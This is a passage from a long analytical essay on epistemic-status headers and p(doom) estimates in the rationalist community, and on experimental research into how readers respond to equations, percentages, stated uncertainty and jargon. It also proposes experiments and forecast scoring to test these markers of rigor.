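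Later imitators mostly copied the free text. Krycho credits LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and the blogger Sarah Constantin, and opened the post announcing the new headers with "extremely confident". Zuegel left a well-researched essay unpublished for years because the opposite conclusion seemed just as easy to defend, then realized while explaining this to a friend that a written piece could carry the same caveat. The LessWrong parody *Epistemic status: poetry* strings together mock headers, including "divine revelation", and relies on readers having seen many real ones.

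### The proposal of August 2018

In August 2018 Raemon, one of LessWrong's developers, proposed making the header an official field on the form for submitting posts. Raemon gave the proposal, *Feature idea epistemic status*, its own header, "My best guess", and noted there that the idea had felt good to each of the two or three people Raemon had talked to. Raemon wanted LessWrong to deserve a reputation for sound reasoning, but also to leave room for loose, playful thinking about new ideas.

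Authors would choose a label from a menu or leave the field empty, and could add a comment in their own words. "Exploratory" was for brainstorming and would invite playful replies. "My Best Guess" meant that the author was fairly sure and ready for serious criticism. "Authoritative" was for clear claims backed by evidence that readers could inspect. The labels would have helped readers judge how far to trust a post and how to comment on it.

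Quanticle, the contributor who mostly ignored headers, supported the field only if it required more than free text. Quanticle thought headers were supposed to let people compare their confidence quickly and so agree sooner, but had become "a bonus field" for authors to show how witty and subversive they were. The examples included "Casual" and a header that listed "all the typical caveats for controversial posts". A friend of quanticle's kept a Tumblr blog of headers that weren't about knowledge. The complaint received more points than any other comment in the thread.

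Raemon agreed that "witty signaling" had increased over the past year and wanted to discourage it, partly because the jokes work only while most headers are serious. But Raemon thought that restricting every header to one menu would lose too much, because the extra words often carry information. Quanticle offered to accept a comment of up to 140 characters if authors first chose from the menu, and another developer replied that the team had roughly that in mind.

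Adam Zerner defended informal headers, arguing that readers can infer a lot from them. He took "casual" to suggest that the author had done little research, had asked for little feedback, and was moderately confident, since an author who was very sure or very doubtful would probably have said so. He conceded that another of quanticle's examples was hard to understand.

Said Achmiz objected that such inferences require shared background. Achmiz had read these writers since before LessWrong existed but still often lacked that background, and sometimes wondered whether they were writing only for their local friends. If the aim was to build a close, insular community, Achmiz wrote, illegible headers were fine or even desirable. Zerner replied that many hints rely only on a very widely shared culture. For example, when someone answers "How are you?" with "good" and then goes silent, most people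 understand that the conversation is over.

Zerner's defense works best for regular readers, who know what a given author usually writes. It does little for newcomers, who can interpret a statement such as "I spent an hour on this" much more easily than a mood. A reader called Slider later described coming across headers in random posts and concluding, "I don't know what these people are doing, so I can't really participate." This is direct evidence that headers can put off a newcomer, but it comes from one person and concerns outsiders as readers, whereas the outsider discount concerns them as authors.

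Other members disagreed about whether a fixed menu would help. Vladimir Nesov compared it to a multiple-choice test on which every answer is slightly wrong. Quanticle replied that losing nuance is bad for the writer but helps the reader, who can compare and filter posts. A member called Pattern listed at least six purposes that headers already served, including stating the author's expertise, disclaiming legal responsibility and warning readers about politics or heavy mathematics. A scale from "exploratory" to "authoritative" covers few of these purposes.

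Gordon Seidoh Worley wanted people to write better and put their doubts in the text rather than in a header, which often felt to Worley like copying Alexander. Raemon answered with a post by Constantin that had sounded much more confident than she was. When readers complained, she explained that trying to sound modest enough made it harder to think. A header would let her write plainly and state her confidence separately. Worley had the opposite experience and found that choosing suitably cautious words made vague beliefs clear. If both accounts are accurate, headers help some writers think and let others skip useful work.

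The thread ends without a decision. About four years later, someone was still suggesting that a "Synthetic" label be added to the menu for text written by AI. Headers remain an optional custom on the EA Forum, and authors phrase them as they like.

The participants had not counted how many headers were jokes. One member asked whether Raemon had tried the proposed labels on a sample of existing posts, and Raemon had not. Zerner doubted that abuse was serious but could not think of concrete cases. The thread is good evidence that members noticed empty headers and disagreed about how much they mattered, but it doesn't reliably indicate how common those headers were, especially since people who dislike a custom have more reason to join a discussion about changing it.

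### Deleting the words "epistemic status"

*Epistemic status: an explainer and some thoughts*, the EA Forum's guide to the custom, reproduces twelve real headers. None gives a percentage for the post's main claim. Five contain details a reader could ask about, such as forty hours of work, experience on five consulting projects or reliance on one small random sample. One warns of "highly motivated reasoning", and another describes only the tone of a rambling autobiographical post. These headers were chosen as illustrations, so they may be better than average, but they show that a free-text header can contain specific statements that are risky to fake.

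Most of the twelve express a lot of uncertainty. The guide's author noticed this too, and would like writers to commit more often to views they hold.

The guide also warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions despite a header saying the thoughts are rough, particularly when the author has status. The header may also leave the author falsely confident of having warned them. The guide therefore recommends repeating serious doubts in the body of the post. This conflicts with Raemon's idea of keeping an author's statement of confidence separate from the rest of the writing. The disagreement depends on how readers respond to caveats, which an experiment could test.

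Forum users later argued over the phrase "epistemic status" itself. One critic called it unnecessary jargon for "confidence level". A defender replied that it also covers the grounds for confidence, such as being a physics professor when making a claim about physics.

Another participant suggested testing the label by deleting the words "epistemic status" from a post's header and seeing whether the note still works. This participant thought it works about as well. The physics example is a reply to the critic who wanted to say "confidence level", but not to the deletion test, because "I am a physics professor" means the same thing without the label.

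The test also works on the guide's examples. "Writing off-the-cuff about issues I haven't thought about in a while" makes sense without the words "epistemic status" in front of it. The familiar label helps regular readers find the note and shows that the author knows the custom. Deleting it helps newcomers, and the guide acknowledges that the term can disorient them and suggests linking it to an explanation. One EA Forum member, who admitted to sometimes using jargon to feel clever or to signal being an insider, decided to drop the phrase and keep the note. Because this loses no information about the post, it is hard to defend the phrase as an aid to reasoning.

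However, the deletion test does not detect hollow compliance, because a false "I spent forty hours on this" also reads just as well without the label.

### One number for several events

The dispute over p(doom) has the same elements, but the marker is a number. In one post, a LessWrong member urged people concerned about AI risk to stop using the term, arguing that it is ambiguous, persuades nobody, and has become a badge of group membership. The post opens with the epistemic status "Complete speculation, somewhat informed by copious arguing about the subject on Twitter." The header is a joke, but it also describes the evidence behind the post.

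The first ambiguity in p(doom) is which event it refers to. Some people use it for the chance that AI kills everyone, while others include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The estimate may cover only this century or have no time limit. Some people also include nuclear war and climate change. The older term "existential risk" has the same problem, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, while many people take it to mean only extinction.

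A comment on the post illustrates the result with an imagined conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that people will probably lose control to AI. She is not especially worried that it will kill them. Bob largely agrees and puts the loss of control at 95%, but he uses "doom" only for extinction, so he gives his p(doom) as 5%. He adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks a loss of control is very unlikely.

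| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stated p(doom) | 90% | 5% |
| What "doom" means | Loss of control | Extinction |
| Probability of losing control | 90% | 95% |
| View of losing control | A catastrophe | An acceptable price |

Their stated numbers are 85 points apart, but their estimates of the chance that people lose control differ by only five points, and Bob's is higher. They mainly disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable, which no forecast could settle. If they looked for a double crux by asking why Alice's number was so much higher, they would spend their time trying to explain a large difference in forecasts that doesn't exist.

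Two people can also give the same p(doom) but disagree about where the risk lies. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 25% chance that someone will soon build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and an 80% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if they did. Dan is certain that someone will build it soon but puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if they do. If there is no other route to catastrophe, both have a p(doom) of 20% (0.25 × 0.8 for Carla and 1 × 0.2 for Dan). Carla has reason to work on keeping governments committed to restraint, while Dan thinks restraint is hopeless and would rather make the systems safer. Several LessWrong members therefore recommend giving separate probabilities for different outcomes, or for what happens under particular conditions.

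Precision also causes confusion. One commenter complained that any p(doom) could be wrong by a factor of ten and so was compatible with anything from almost 0% to 100%. Another replied that the error should apply to the odds. An estimate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53%, and dividing by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1%. That range is very wide, but it excludes the view that catastrophe is almost certain. A rough number can be informative if the author states its range, which people rarely do with p(doom).

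### Persuasion and membership

The post's complaint about persuasion came from arguments with supporters of faster AI development, who dismissed the number as invented. When the author tried to explain probability to them, some rejected probability altogether. The author noted that campaigners had warned the public about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without first making people argue about personal probabilities. Most people find both percentages and the claim that AI might kill everyone strange, and may reject both if they meet them together. The author suggested introducing percentages in easy cases, such as a 60% chance of going to a party, and telling general audiences simply that AI is risky.

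Commenters disputed this advice. One expected "It's risky" to start a fruitless debate about how every technology has risks, which people could escape only by discussing probabilities. The author answered that the other side would then have brought up probability themselves, making it easier to discuss. Neither cited evidence beyond experience with online arguments.

The author's last charge was that p(doom) had become a shibboleth, with people using a high number to start conversations and show that they belonged, and opponents using "doomer" to dismiss everyone concerned about AI at once. A commenter objected that believing in a substantial chance of extinction is itself a much stronger badge than the term. The author replied that many people respond to familiar phrases more than to the ideas behind them. But the objection matters for any test of the shibboleth claim, because members of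 a group that worries about AI will report high numbers even if none of them is signaling. High numbers among members would therefore not show that they use the number as a badge.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues for keeping the number as a quick way to find out where someone stands. Its author asks employees of leading AI companies for theirs. If the answer is below 1%, the author thinks the person probably does not know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways", and might benefit from an explanation. If it is 80%, the two can skip the explanation and discuss what someone in that job should do. With the public, the number can open a conversation about reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, reportedly puts the chance of extinction above 50%, and the author thinks this gives people a reason to look at the arguments.

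Even while defending p(doom), the author considers it of little use between people who already know the arguments and does not think the term is worth spreading. The author says that people mean different things by it, defer to one another's numbers, and may hide a view that differs from those around them, but adds that all this would happen without explicit percentages. The author's own number is about 80%, though they warn that they are "widely uncalibrated on such things".

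On this account, p(doom) is mainly a way to sort people, and it can sort them wrongly. Bob's 5% would put him far from Alice although they expect nearly the same future. A number below 1% is also only weak evidence that someone is ignorant of the arguments. In one study, a group of skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and a related study found that skeptics expected sweeping changes to be slow and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Such people may be wrong and still know the arguments. Another LessWrong member complains that people at both extremes use p(doom) to decide whom to ignore. If so, people are ignored because of their conclusions, which is a different problem from the outsider discount, where they are ignored because of their style.

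### Better questions

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), though many readers associate it with him and at least one long-time member assumed he had more or less coined it. He thinks forcing intuitions about AI into numbers can distort them, and as early as 2008 he advised against producing probabilities from procedures that do not involve numbers. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

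His question directs attention to causes and remedies, but critics on LessWrong found it at least as ambiguous as the number. It does not specify whether the policy belongs to one government, the United Nations or the leading companies. Several measures might be enough together even if none is enough alone. "Prevent" also leaves a probability unstated, since a policy that cuts the risk to 1% and one that cuts it to 10% are both improvements. One member found this objection pedantic, writing that when someone asks how to fix a door, "replace the hinge" is a useful answer and nobody demands the probability that it will work. Another replied that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors. People in 1920 who asked for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years would have had no such answer.

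People who work on AI risk also need probabilities to choose between projects. One participant in the dispute constantly compares the chance of an AI takeover under different assumptions about the systems and the companies that build them. This participant would think it absurd never to give an overall estimate. Another puts no numbers in posts, because about half of the comments would otherwise be about the number. Both can be right, since a number that helps its author plan may still distract readers.

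The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment. A government that restricts companies on that basis would struggle to justify the decision to people who judge differently, though it may have other grounds for acting on AI risk.

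Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to separate what experts expect from how much they know. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. He starts with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If you judge by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so what Lohn calls your Belief is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility exists because you haven't seen those three sides. Once you have seen every side, the probability, Belief and Plausibility are equal.

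Lohn represents an expert's view of AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Probability is C / (C + N), the share of the expert's certainty that points to catastrophe. A Probability of 25% could therefore come from an expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, or from one with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, who admits to knowing almost nothing.

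Lohn applies this to the study with the skeptical group, in which a "concerned" group put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, 250 times the skeptical group's estimate. He shows that the two groups could have the same Belief.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (Belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
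| Probability | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Plausibility | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |

If these were their views, they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much anyone knows. But the table shows only that this is mathematically possible, and the groups' stated reasons suggest to Lohn that their Beliefs did differ. The example also depends on leaving ignorance out of the probability. If each group instead divided its ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the skeptics would report about 25% and the concerned group about 50%, a ratio of about 2 instead of 250.

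The distinction also affects how experts' views combine. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, they mostly confirm each other's optimism. The standard rule for combining them then divides the chance that both point to catastrophe (0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03) by the chance that both point the same way (0.03 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.71), which gives about 4%. The same two statements can therefore support 4% or 32%, and a p(doom) doesn't show whether the rest is ignorance or certainty of no catastrophe.

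Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. He acknowledges that experts would still be guessing, that they have less practice with Belief than with probability, and that different rules for combining their answers can give strange results. He aims for clearer communication rather than greater accuracy.

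The extra questions resemble the best headers, which state the author's grounds as well as their confidence. Someone who reports 25% and admits to knowing almost nothing gives readers a reason to treat the number as tentative. But Lohn's method would not help Alice and Bob until they agreed on what counts as doom. It would not reveal careless experts either, because they could make up all three numbers.

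## Experiments: how readers judge numbers, hedges and jargon

If experts can make up their numbers, it matters how readily readers believe those numbers. Psychologists study this by randomly assigning people to read similar claims in different wording, then comparing their judgments. Nobody appears to have done this with posts about AI risk, but experiments on equations, percentages, ranges and admissions of doubt show how other readers respond to similar signs of care.

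Many of these experiments report an effect size called d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the usual spread of ratings within a group. By convention a d of 0.2 is small and a d of 0.8 is large.

### Equations and exact figures

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read two published abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract described food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other described the effect of a criminal record on job applications. For each participant, one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end. It introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation that Eriksson had taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

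| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain was small, with a d of about 0.2. The equation did not raise ratings on average among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, although a group of 69 is too small to rule out a gain of two or three points. But the gain was at least as large among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

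A reader who could not follow the equation might reasonably have guessed that the researchers had done extra work, and would have been wrong only because Eriksson had planted it. Readers with mathematical training could see that the equation did not belong, which fits the idea from signaling theory that well-informed readers rely less on signals. Eriksson cautions that the experiment did not test mathematical skill directly and that people in different fields also differ in other ways. But he points to a similar result in an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, where non-experts, but not neuroscientists, found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience.

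Many LessWrong readers know enough mathematics to spot a nonsense equation. They may be easier to impress on subjects they know less well, such as how a government department enforces a safety law.

Exact figures can also make a speaker seem more credible. In a study by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), participants judged people who gave exact answers, such as "2,611 miles", to be more confident than people who gave round ones, such as "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, which InvestmentNews describes in *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 people played a game modeled on *The Price Is Right*. They guessed prices after seeing suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63. When they then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had been more precise. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Precisely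 right. No doubt. Trust me*, points out that a charlatan could exploit this preference.

The preference for precise figures is sometimes reasonable, since someone who knows that an item costs $63 will say so. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take precision as a cue for expertise unless it seems unwarranted. A p(doom) of 23.7% would strike most readers as absurd, and authors usually give round numbers. Credences in posts therefore probably gain less from looking exact than the figures in these experiments did.

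Listeners also infer what kind of person is speaking from exact figures. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments that compared "forty-nine minutes" with "about fifty minutes" and "fifty minutes". The choice affected the speaker's apparent status and how much solidarity listeners felt, and the effects depended on the setting. *Imprecise personae* tests the reverse, whether impressions of the speaker affect how precisely people interpret a number. Participants chose pictures to match descriptions such as "The price is $200" and interpreted the number more precisely when the speaker seemed "nerdy" than when the speaker seemed "chill".

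A forum reader might do something similar, taking "30%" as a considered estimate from an author who seems to be a rationalist but as a figure of speech from an outside economist. The two authors would then get different amounts of credit for stating the same credence.

Readers' trust in numbers may be partly justified. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* presents evidence that experts tend to choose numbers when they want to inform people and words when they want to push them toward a conclusion. One proposed reason is that writing down a false number feels more like lying than choosing a slanted phrase. But those experts could choose between the two. On a forum where everyone expects credences, authors who mainly want to persuade will state them too, so readers can infer less about an author's motives from a number.

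### Two ways of admitting doubt

General readers respond very differently to an author who writes "I am not sure about this" than to one who expresses doubt by giving a probability.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people predicted the results of basketball or baseball games after receiving advice, and earned more if they were right. All of the advice was good, because it was based on well-calibrated betting market odds. Gaertig and Simmons varied how certain the advice was and how confident the adviser sounded.

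| Wording of the advice | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but …" | Worse than advice from a confident adviser |
| "The Chicago Cubs will probably win" | Worse than a flat prediction |
| "I am 57% confident that …" | About the same as a flat prediction |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Better than a flat prediction |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Better than a flat prediction |

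*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) found that participants followed uncertain advice as readily as certain advice. When they had to choose between an adviser who made flat predictions and one who gave approximate chances, more than four in five chose the second. The paper concludes that people want advisers who are sure about how uncertain things are. The researcher, who prepares population projections for local councils, had expected clients to prefer certainty.

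"There is a 57% chance" also contains information that "will win" leaves out. Participants presumably knew that a baseball team can lose, so they may have preferred the percentage because it was a better answer. The reaction to "I am not sure but" is harder to justify in that way, because people marked down the unsure advisers even though their information was as good as anyone else's.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later added a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, to numerical forecasts. In all but one of the studies they describe, people were more likely to replace their own forecast with an adviser's when the adviser's included an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

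These studies concerned predictions. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied uncertainty about facts in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. A third of them saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Another third also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

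On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement in words. The fall with the range was too small to be statistically significant. The fall with words had a d of 0.75, which means that the average reader of the vague statement trusted the number less than about three-quarters of those who read only the estimate. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the results of their first four experiments, they found these effect sizes:

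| | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fourth experiment used a nationally representative British sample and a divisive subject, migration. The results broadly matched the predictions that Van der Bles and colleagues had registered in advance. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall but responded to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

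The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered a few questions. Some had seen a rate of 3.9%, some "an estimated 3.9%", and some the same estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. These readers had volunteered to answer and already trusted the statisticians, so others might react more strongly.

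The unemployment range in the first experiment excluded an error of more than about 5%. The ranges for tigers and temperature were proportionally wider but also set limits, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" set none. Readers who trusted the number less after reading the vague statement were responding sensibly to a less informative sentence, so their reaction does not necessarily show that people object to doubt expressed in words. A specific statement of doubt in words, such as "probably within 5%", might do no more harm than a range, but van der Bles and colleagues did not test one.

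In their second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width had no clear effect on how uncertain they thought the figure was. In the third, adding the word "estimated" did not make people see any uncertainty. Readers noticed the presence of a range more than its width, and they overlooked a routine word of caution. They might overlook "fairly confident" in a header for the same reason. The width result also gives some support to Ezra Klein's fear that readers respond to the presence of a percentage without thinking about what it implies. However, people who know little about unemployment statistics would struggle to say whether any range was wide.

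Klein also feared that a percentage makes readers less skeptical of the author, but the evidence on this is mixed. Participants tended to prefer advisers who stated chances as percentages but were no more likely to follow their advice. Confidence intervals tended to make people more willing to adopt a forecast. However, none of the ways of expressing uncertainty about facts significantly increased trust.

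For someone writing a post, these results favor "I put 30% on this" over "I may be badly wrong about this". The second phrasing is common in headers and may reduce an unknown author's credibility with general readers, even if the argument is as good as anyone else's.

### After the error comes out

Confident speakers gain credibility at first but can lose more of it if they turn out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this in two experiments with college students. In the second, described in *Courtroom confidence backfires* (2007), 103 people judged two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They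 then found the uncertain witness more credible.

The students seem to have been judging calibration, loosely meaning whether each witness was sure only when they had reason to be. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two further experiments in which participants again chose between opposing witnesses. Credibility depended on whether witnesses had good reason to believe what they said, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. An honest, reasonable mistake therefore hurt a witness's credibility less than unfounded confidence did.

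Vullioud, Clément and colleagues propose in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that listeners have a reason to accept a confident speaker's message because the speaker is committed to it and loses reputation if it proves unreliable. Their explanation applies signaling theory's idea of a penalty for false signals to how sure someone sounds.

The penalty applies only if someone discovers the error. Tenney and colleagues told participants about it during the experiment, whereas a reader of a forecast about AI may have to wait years. The experiments also suggest why a careless author might like modest headers. A modest header may lower the author's credibility a little at first, but it limits the damage if a commenter finds a mistake.

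An author may even be able to sound confident and keep that protection. Tenney, Meikle and Hunsaker propose that the consequences of overconfidence depend on whether a person expresses it in words or through nonverbal behavior. The forceful tone of the posts Klein described, which put a modest percentage above the argument, resembles nonverbal confidence. If the claim turns out false, the author can point to the header. Readers might accept that excuse, or they might remember the tone and blame the author for it. An experiment could test this by revealing the error after people had read the post.

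### Who uses jargon

*Compensatory conspicuous communication* (Brown, Anicich and Galinsky, 2020) reports nine studies of the people who use jargon. According to Columbia Business School, two of these covered the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses, and authors from lower-ranked universities used more complex language and more acronyms. This comparison cannot show that low status was the cause, since universities also differ in what they teach and whom they admit. Brown and colleagues therefore ran experiments with more than 2,600 people in total, and in most of them they made participants feel high or low in status.

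Warren (2020), in *People use jargon to make up for their low standing*, describes an experiment with business students who were entering a competition for start-up ideas. They had to submit one of two descriptions of the same company, one full of jargon and one in plain English. Of the students who believed they were competing against graduates who had already founded companies, 41% chose the jargon, compared with 29% of those who believed their rivals were undergraduates. In another experiment, people played academics presenting their work in an online chat. Those told that they taught at a small community college and that others in the field looked down on them used more jargon than those told they were respected researchers at an Ivy League university.

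Participants who felt low in status paid more attention to how the audience would judge them, which could explain their choice. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) later found a similar pattern in the titles of conference posters. Academics used more jargon if their institution had low status, and also if they ranked low among their co-authors.

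In the start-up experiment, jargon was weak evidence of *low* status, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 (41% divided by 29%). The students all belonged to the same business school world, so this ratio concerns rank within a group and is compatible with the claim that jargon shows membership in the group. People anxious about their position in a group have the most to gain from showing that they belong.

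The finding suggests that newcomers and little-known members should use phrases like "epistemic status" and "crux" more than admired members do, which a count of forum posts could check. But an unknown author also has more to lose from admitting weakness. If both effects are present, little-known authors will use the vocabulary but make only safe statements with it, such as "fairly confident", and admired authors will be freer to write "I did this in an afternoon", with or without a label.

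Warren asks whether jargon works or whether the audience sees through it. In a partial answer, Brown told Columbia Business School that people are more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person uses them. If forum readers do this too, an outsider who learns the rationalist vocabulary may seem to be trying too hard. Copying the style, the easiest remedy for the outsider discount, would then work worst for the people who need it.

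### What carries over to forum readers

Most participants in these experiments judged a sentence or two from a stranger and had little chance to check the claims. Forum readers may spend half an hour with a post, know the author's earlier work and ask questions in the comments, so they should depend less on surface cues when they read closely. But many only skim, and even they will see a header because it is at the top of the post.

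Forum readers may also interpret doubt differently. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers, people inclined to question their first impressions, considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when high certainty was possible. LessWrong attracts people who value reflection, and the future of AI is very uncertain, so its readers could plausibly reward the hedges that general readers penalize. If so, forum writers and civil servants who are equally sure of a claim could misread each other, with the forum's cautious posts looking weak and the civil servants' brisk memos looking overconfident.

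*Paper summary*, a LessWrong post about the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, concludes that it is fine to state uncertainty to the public in numbers. The experiments support this for measured quantities, such as unemployment. But a credence in an AI catastrophe isn't based on a survey or sample, and readers may see it as a different sort of number.

In a conference talk, Rude (2023) suggested that research on ranges gives conflicting results because people treat chance and missing knowledge differently. A range might seem wise for a football score but evasive for a fact that an expert ought to know. Lohre (2020) raised a related possibility, that people more readily forgive an adviser who blames doubt on an unpredictable world than one who blames it on their own ignorance. An author writing about AI risk can truthfully say either "nobody can know this yet" or "I have not studied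 this". The second is more useful to a reader who wants to know how much care went into the post, but if Lohre is right, readers will forgive it less readily.

Language models add a difficulty that was absent from these experiments on human advisers, because a model can produce a header, a credence and a plausible crux in seconds for an argument that nobody has examined. People learned to interpret such wording from speakers who usually felt some certainty or doubt and would be embarrassed to be wrong. According to the commitment theory, a confident statement is credible because the speaker will lose something if it is false. A model has no reputation on a forum to lose, so readers should trust its wording only as far as some person is prepared to take responsibility for it.

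### The missing experiment

A direct test would show three versions of the same argument about AI risk to insiders and outsiders who do not know the author. One version would have markers of rigor, one would have none, and one would give the same information as the markers in ordinary words. The third version matters because markers can add information as well as change the style. In the invented example about safety tests, the version with a header also disclosed that the author had spent only an afternoon on it, and a reader who trusted it more or less for that reason would be judging information instead of style.

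- **Bare version.** It gives the argument alone, as in the plain example.
- **Ordinary-words version.** It adds "I wrote this in an afternoon and have never run such tests", the same percentages, and "I would change my mind if researchers showed that systems cannot tell tests from ordinary use".
- **House-style version.** It contains the same facts and percentages, with an "epistemic status" line, "I put 70% on" and "my crux is".

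The difference between the first two versions measures the effect of the information. The difference between the last two measures the effect of the group's style, and is an experimental form of the deletion test that EA Forum members proposed. The last two versions both include percentages, so comparing them tests vocabulary. Numbers are harder to test this way because replacing percentages with words such as "likely" would also remove information.

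The experimenters should use several arguments, some that call for alarm about AI and some that call for calm, because insiders may prefer conclusions they already hold. Half the copies should contain a serious flaw in the reasoning. Both groups of readers should include machine learning researchers, so that the experimenters don't confuse knowledge of the subject with membership in the rationalist community. Each participant should see only one version of any argument, since anyone who saw two would guess the purpose. Readers would rate the argument's credibility, say whether they thought the author belonged to the community, and list any errors they found.

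| Possible result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Readers guess membership more often from the house-style version | The style signals membership |
| Insiders trust the house-style version more than the ordinary-words version, and outsiders do not | Insiders discount arguments without the group's style |
| Both groups judge the ordinary-words version differently from the bare one | Readers use the information in the markers |
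| Readers find fewer flaws in the house-style version | The style discourages checking |

The second result would not explain why insiders preferred the familiar style. They might trust it because it suggests the writer is a member of the group, or because they find it easier to follow. Measuring how long people took to read each version and how much they understood would help distinguish these explanations.

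Suppose the house style raises credibility by 0.4 standard deviations among insiders and has no effect on outsiders. If each person rated one post, the experiment would need about 200 people in each group for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the groups. With three versions and two groups, that makes about 1,200 people, half of them insiders. If the difference were only 0.2, the experiment would need four times as many. Either number would be considerably smaller if each person rated several arguments in different versions, as Eriksson's participants did with two abstracts.

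A forum could also run a simpler trial on its own site, as van der Bles and colleagues did with the BBC. With the authors' permission, it could hide headers from a random half of visitors and compare how the two groups vote and what they ask in the comments. This would capture real reading habits, but most visitors would be insiders and many would recognize the author.

Neither design can detect hollow compliance, which depends on what authors did before they wrote the header. The controlled experiment could come closer with a fourth version, in which a language model adds a header and a crux to an argument without being told to check it. If readers trusted this version as much as one whose author had checked the argument, they would be responding to the wording, unable to tell whether the checking had been done.

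## Forecast records and structured debates: are credences and cruxes tested?

Anyone can later check a credence about a dated event, even though readers may be unable to tell from its wording whether it was careful or careless. Forecasters usually check with the Brier score, the squared-distance measure used in the earlier example to tell the careful author from the imitator. The score runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 1, for complete confidence in the wrong one.

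Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing by December. If she says 70%, she will score 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she hedges by saying 50%, she will score 0.25 whether or not the bill passes.

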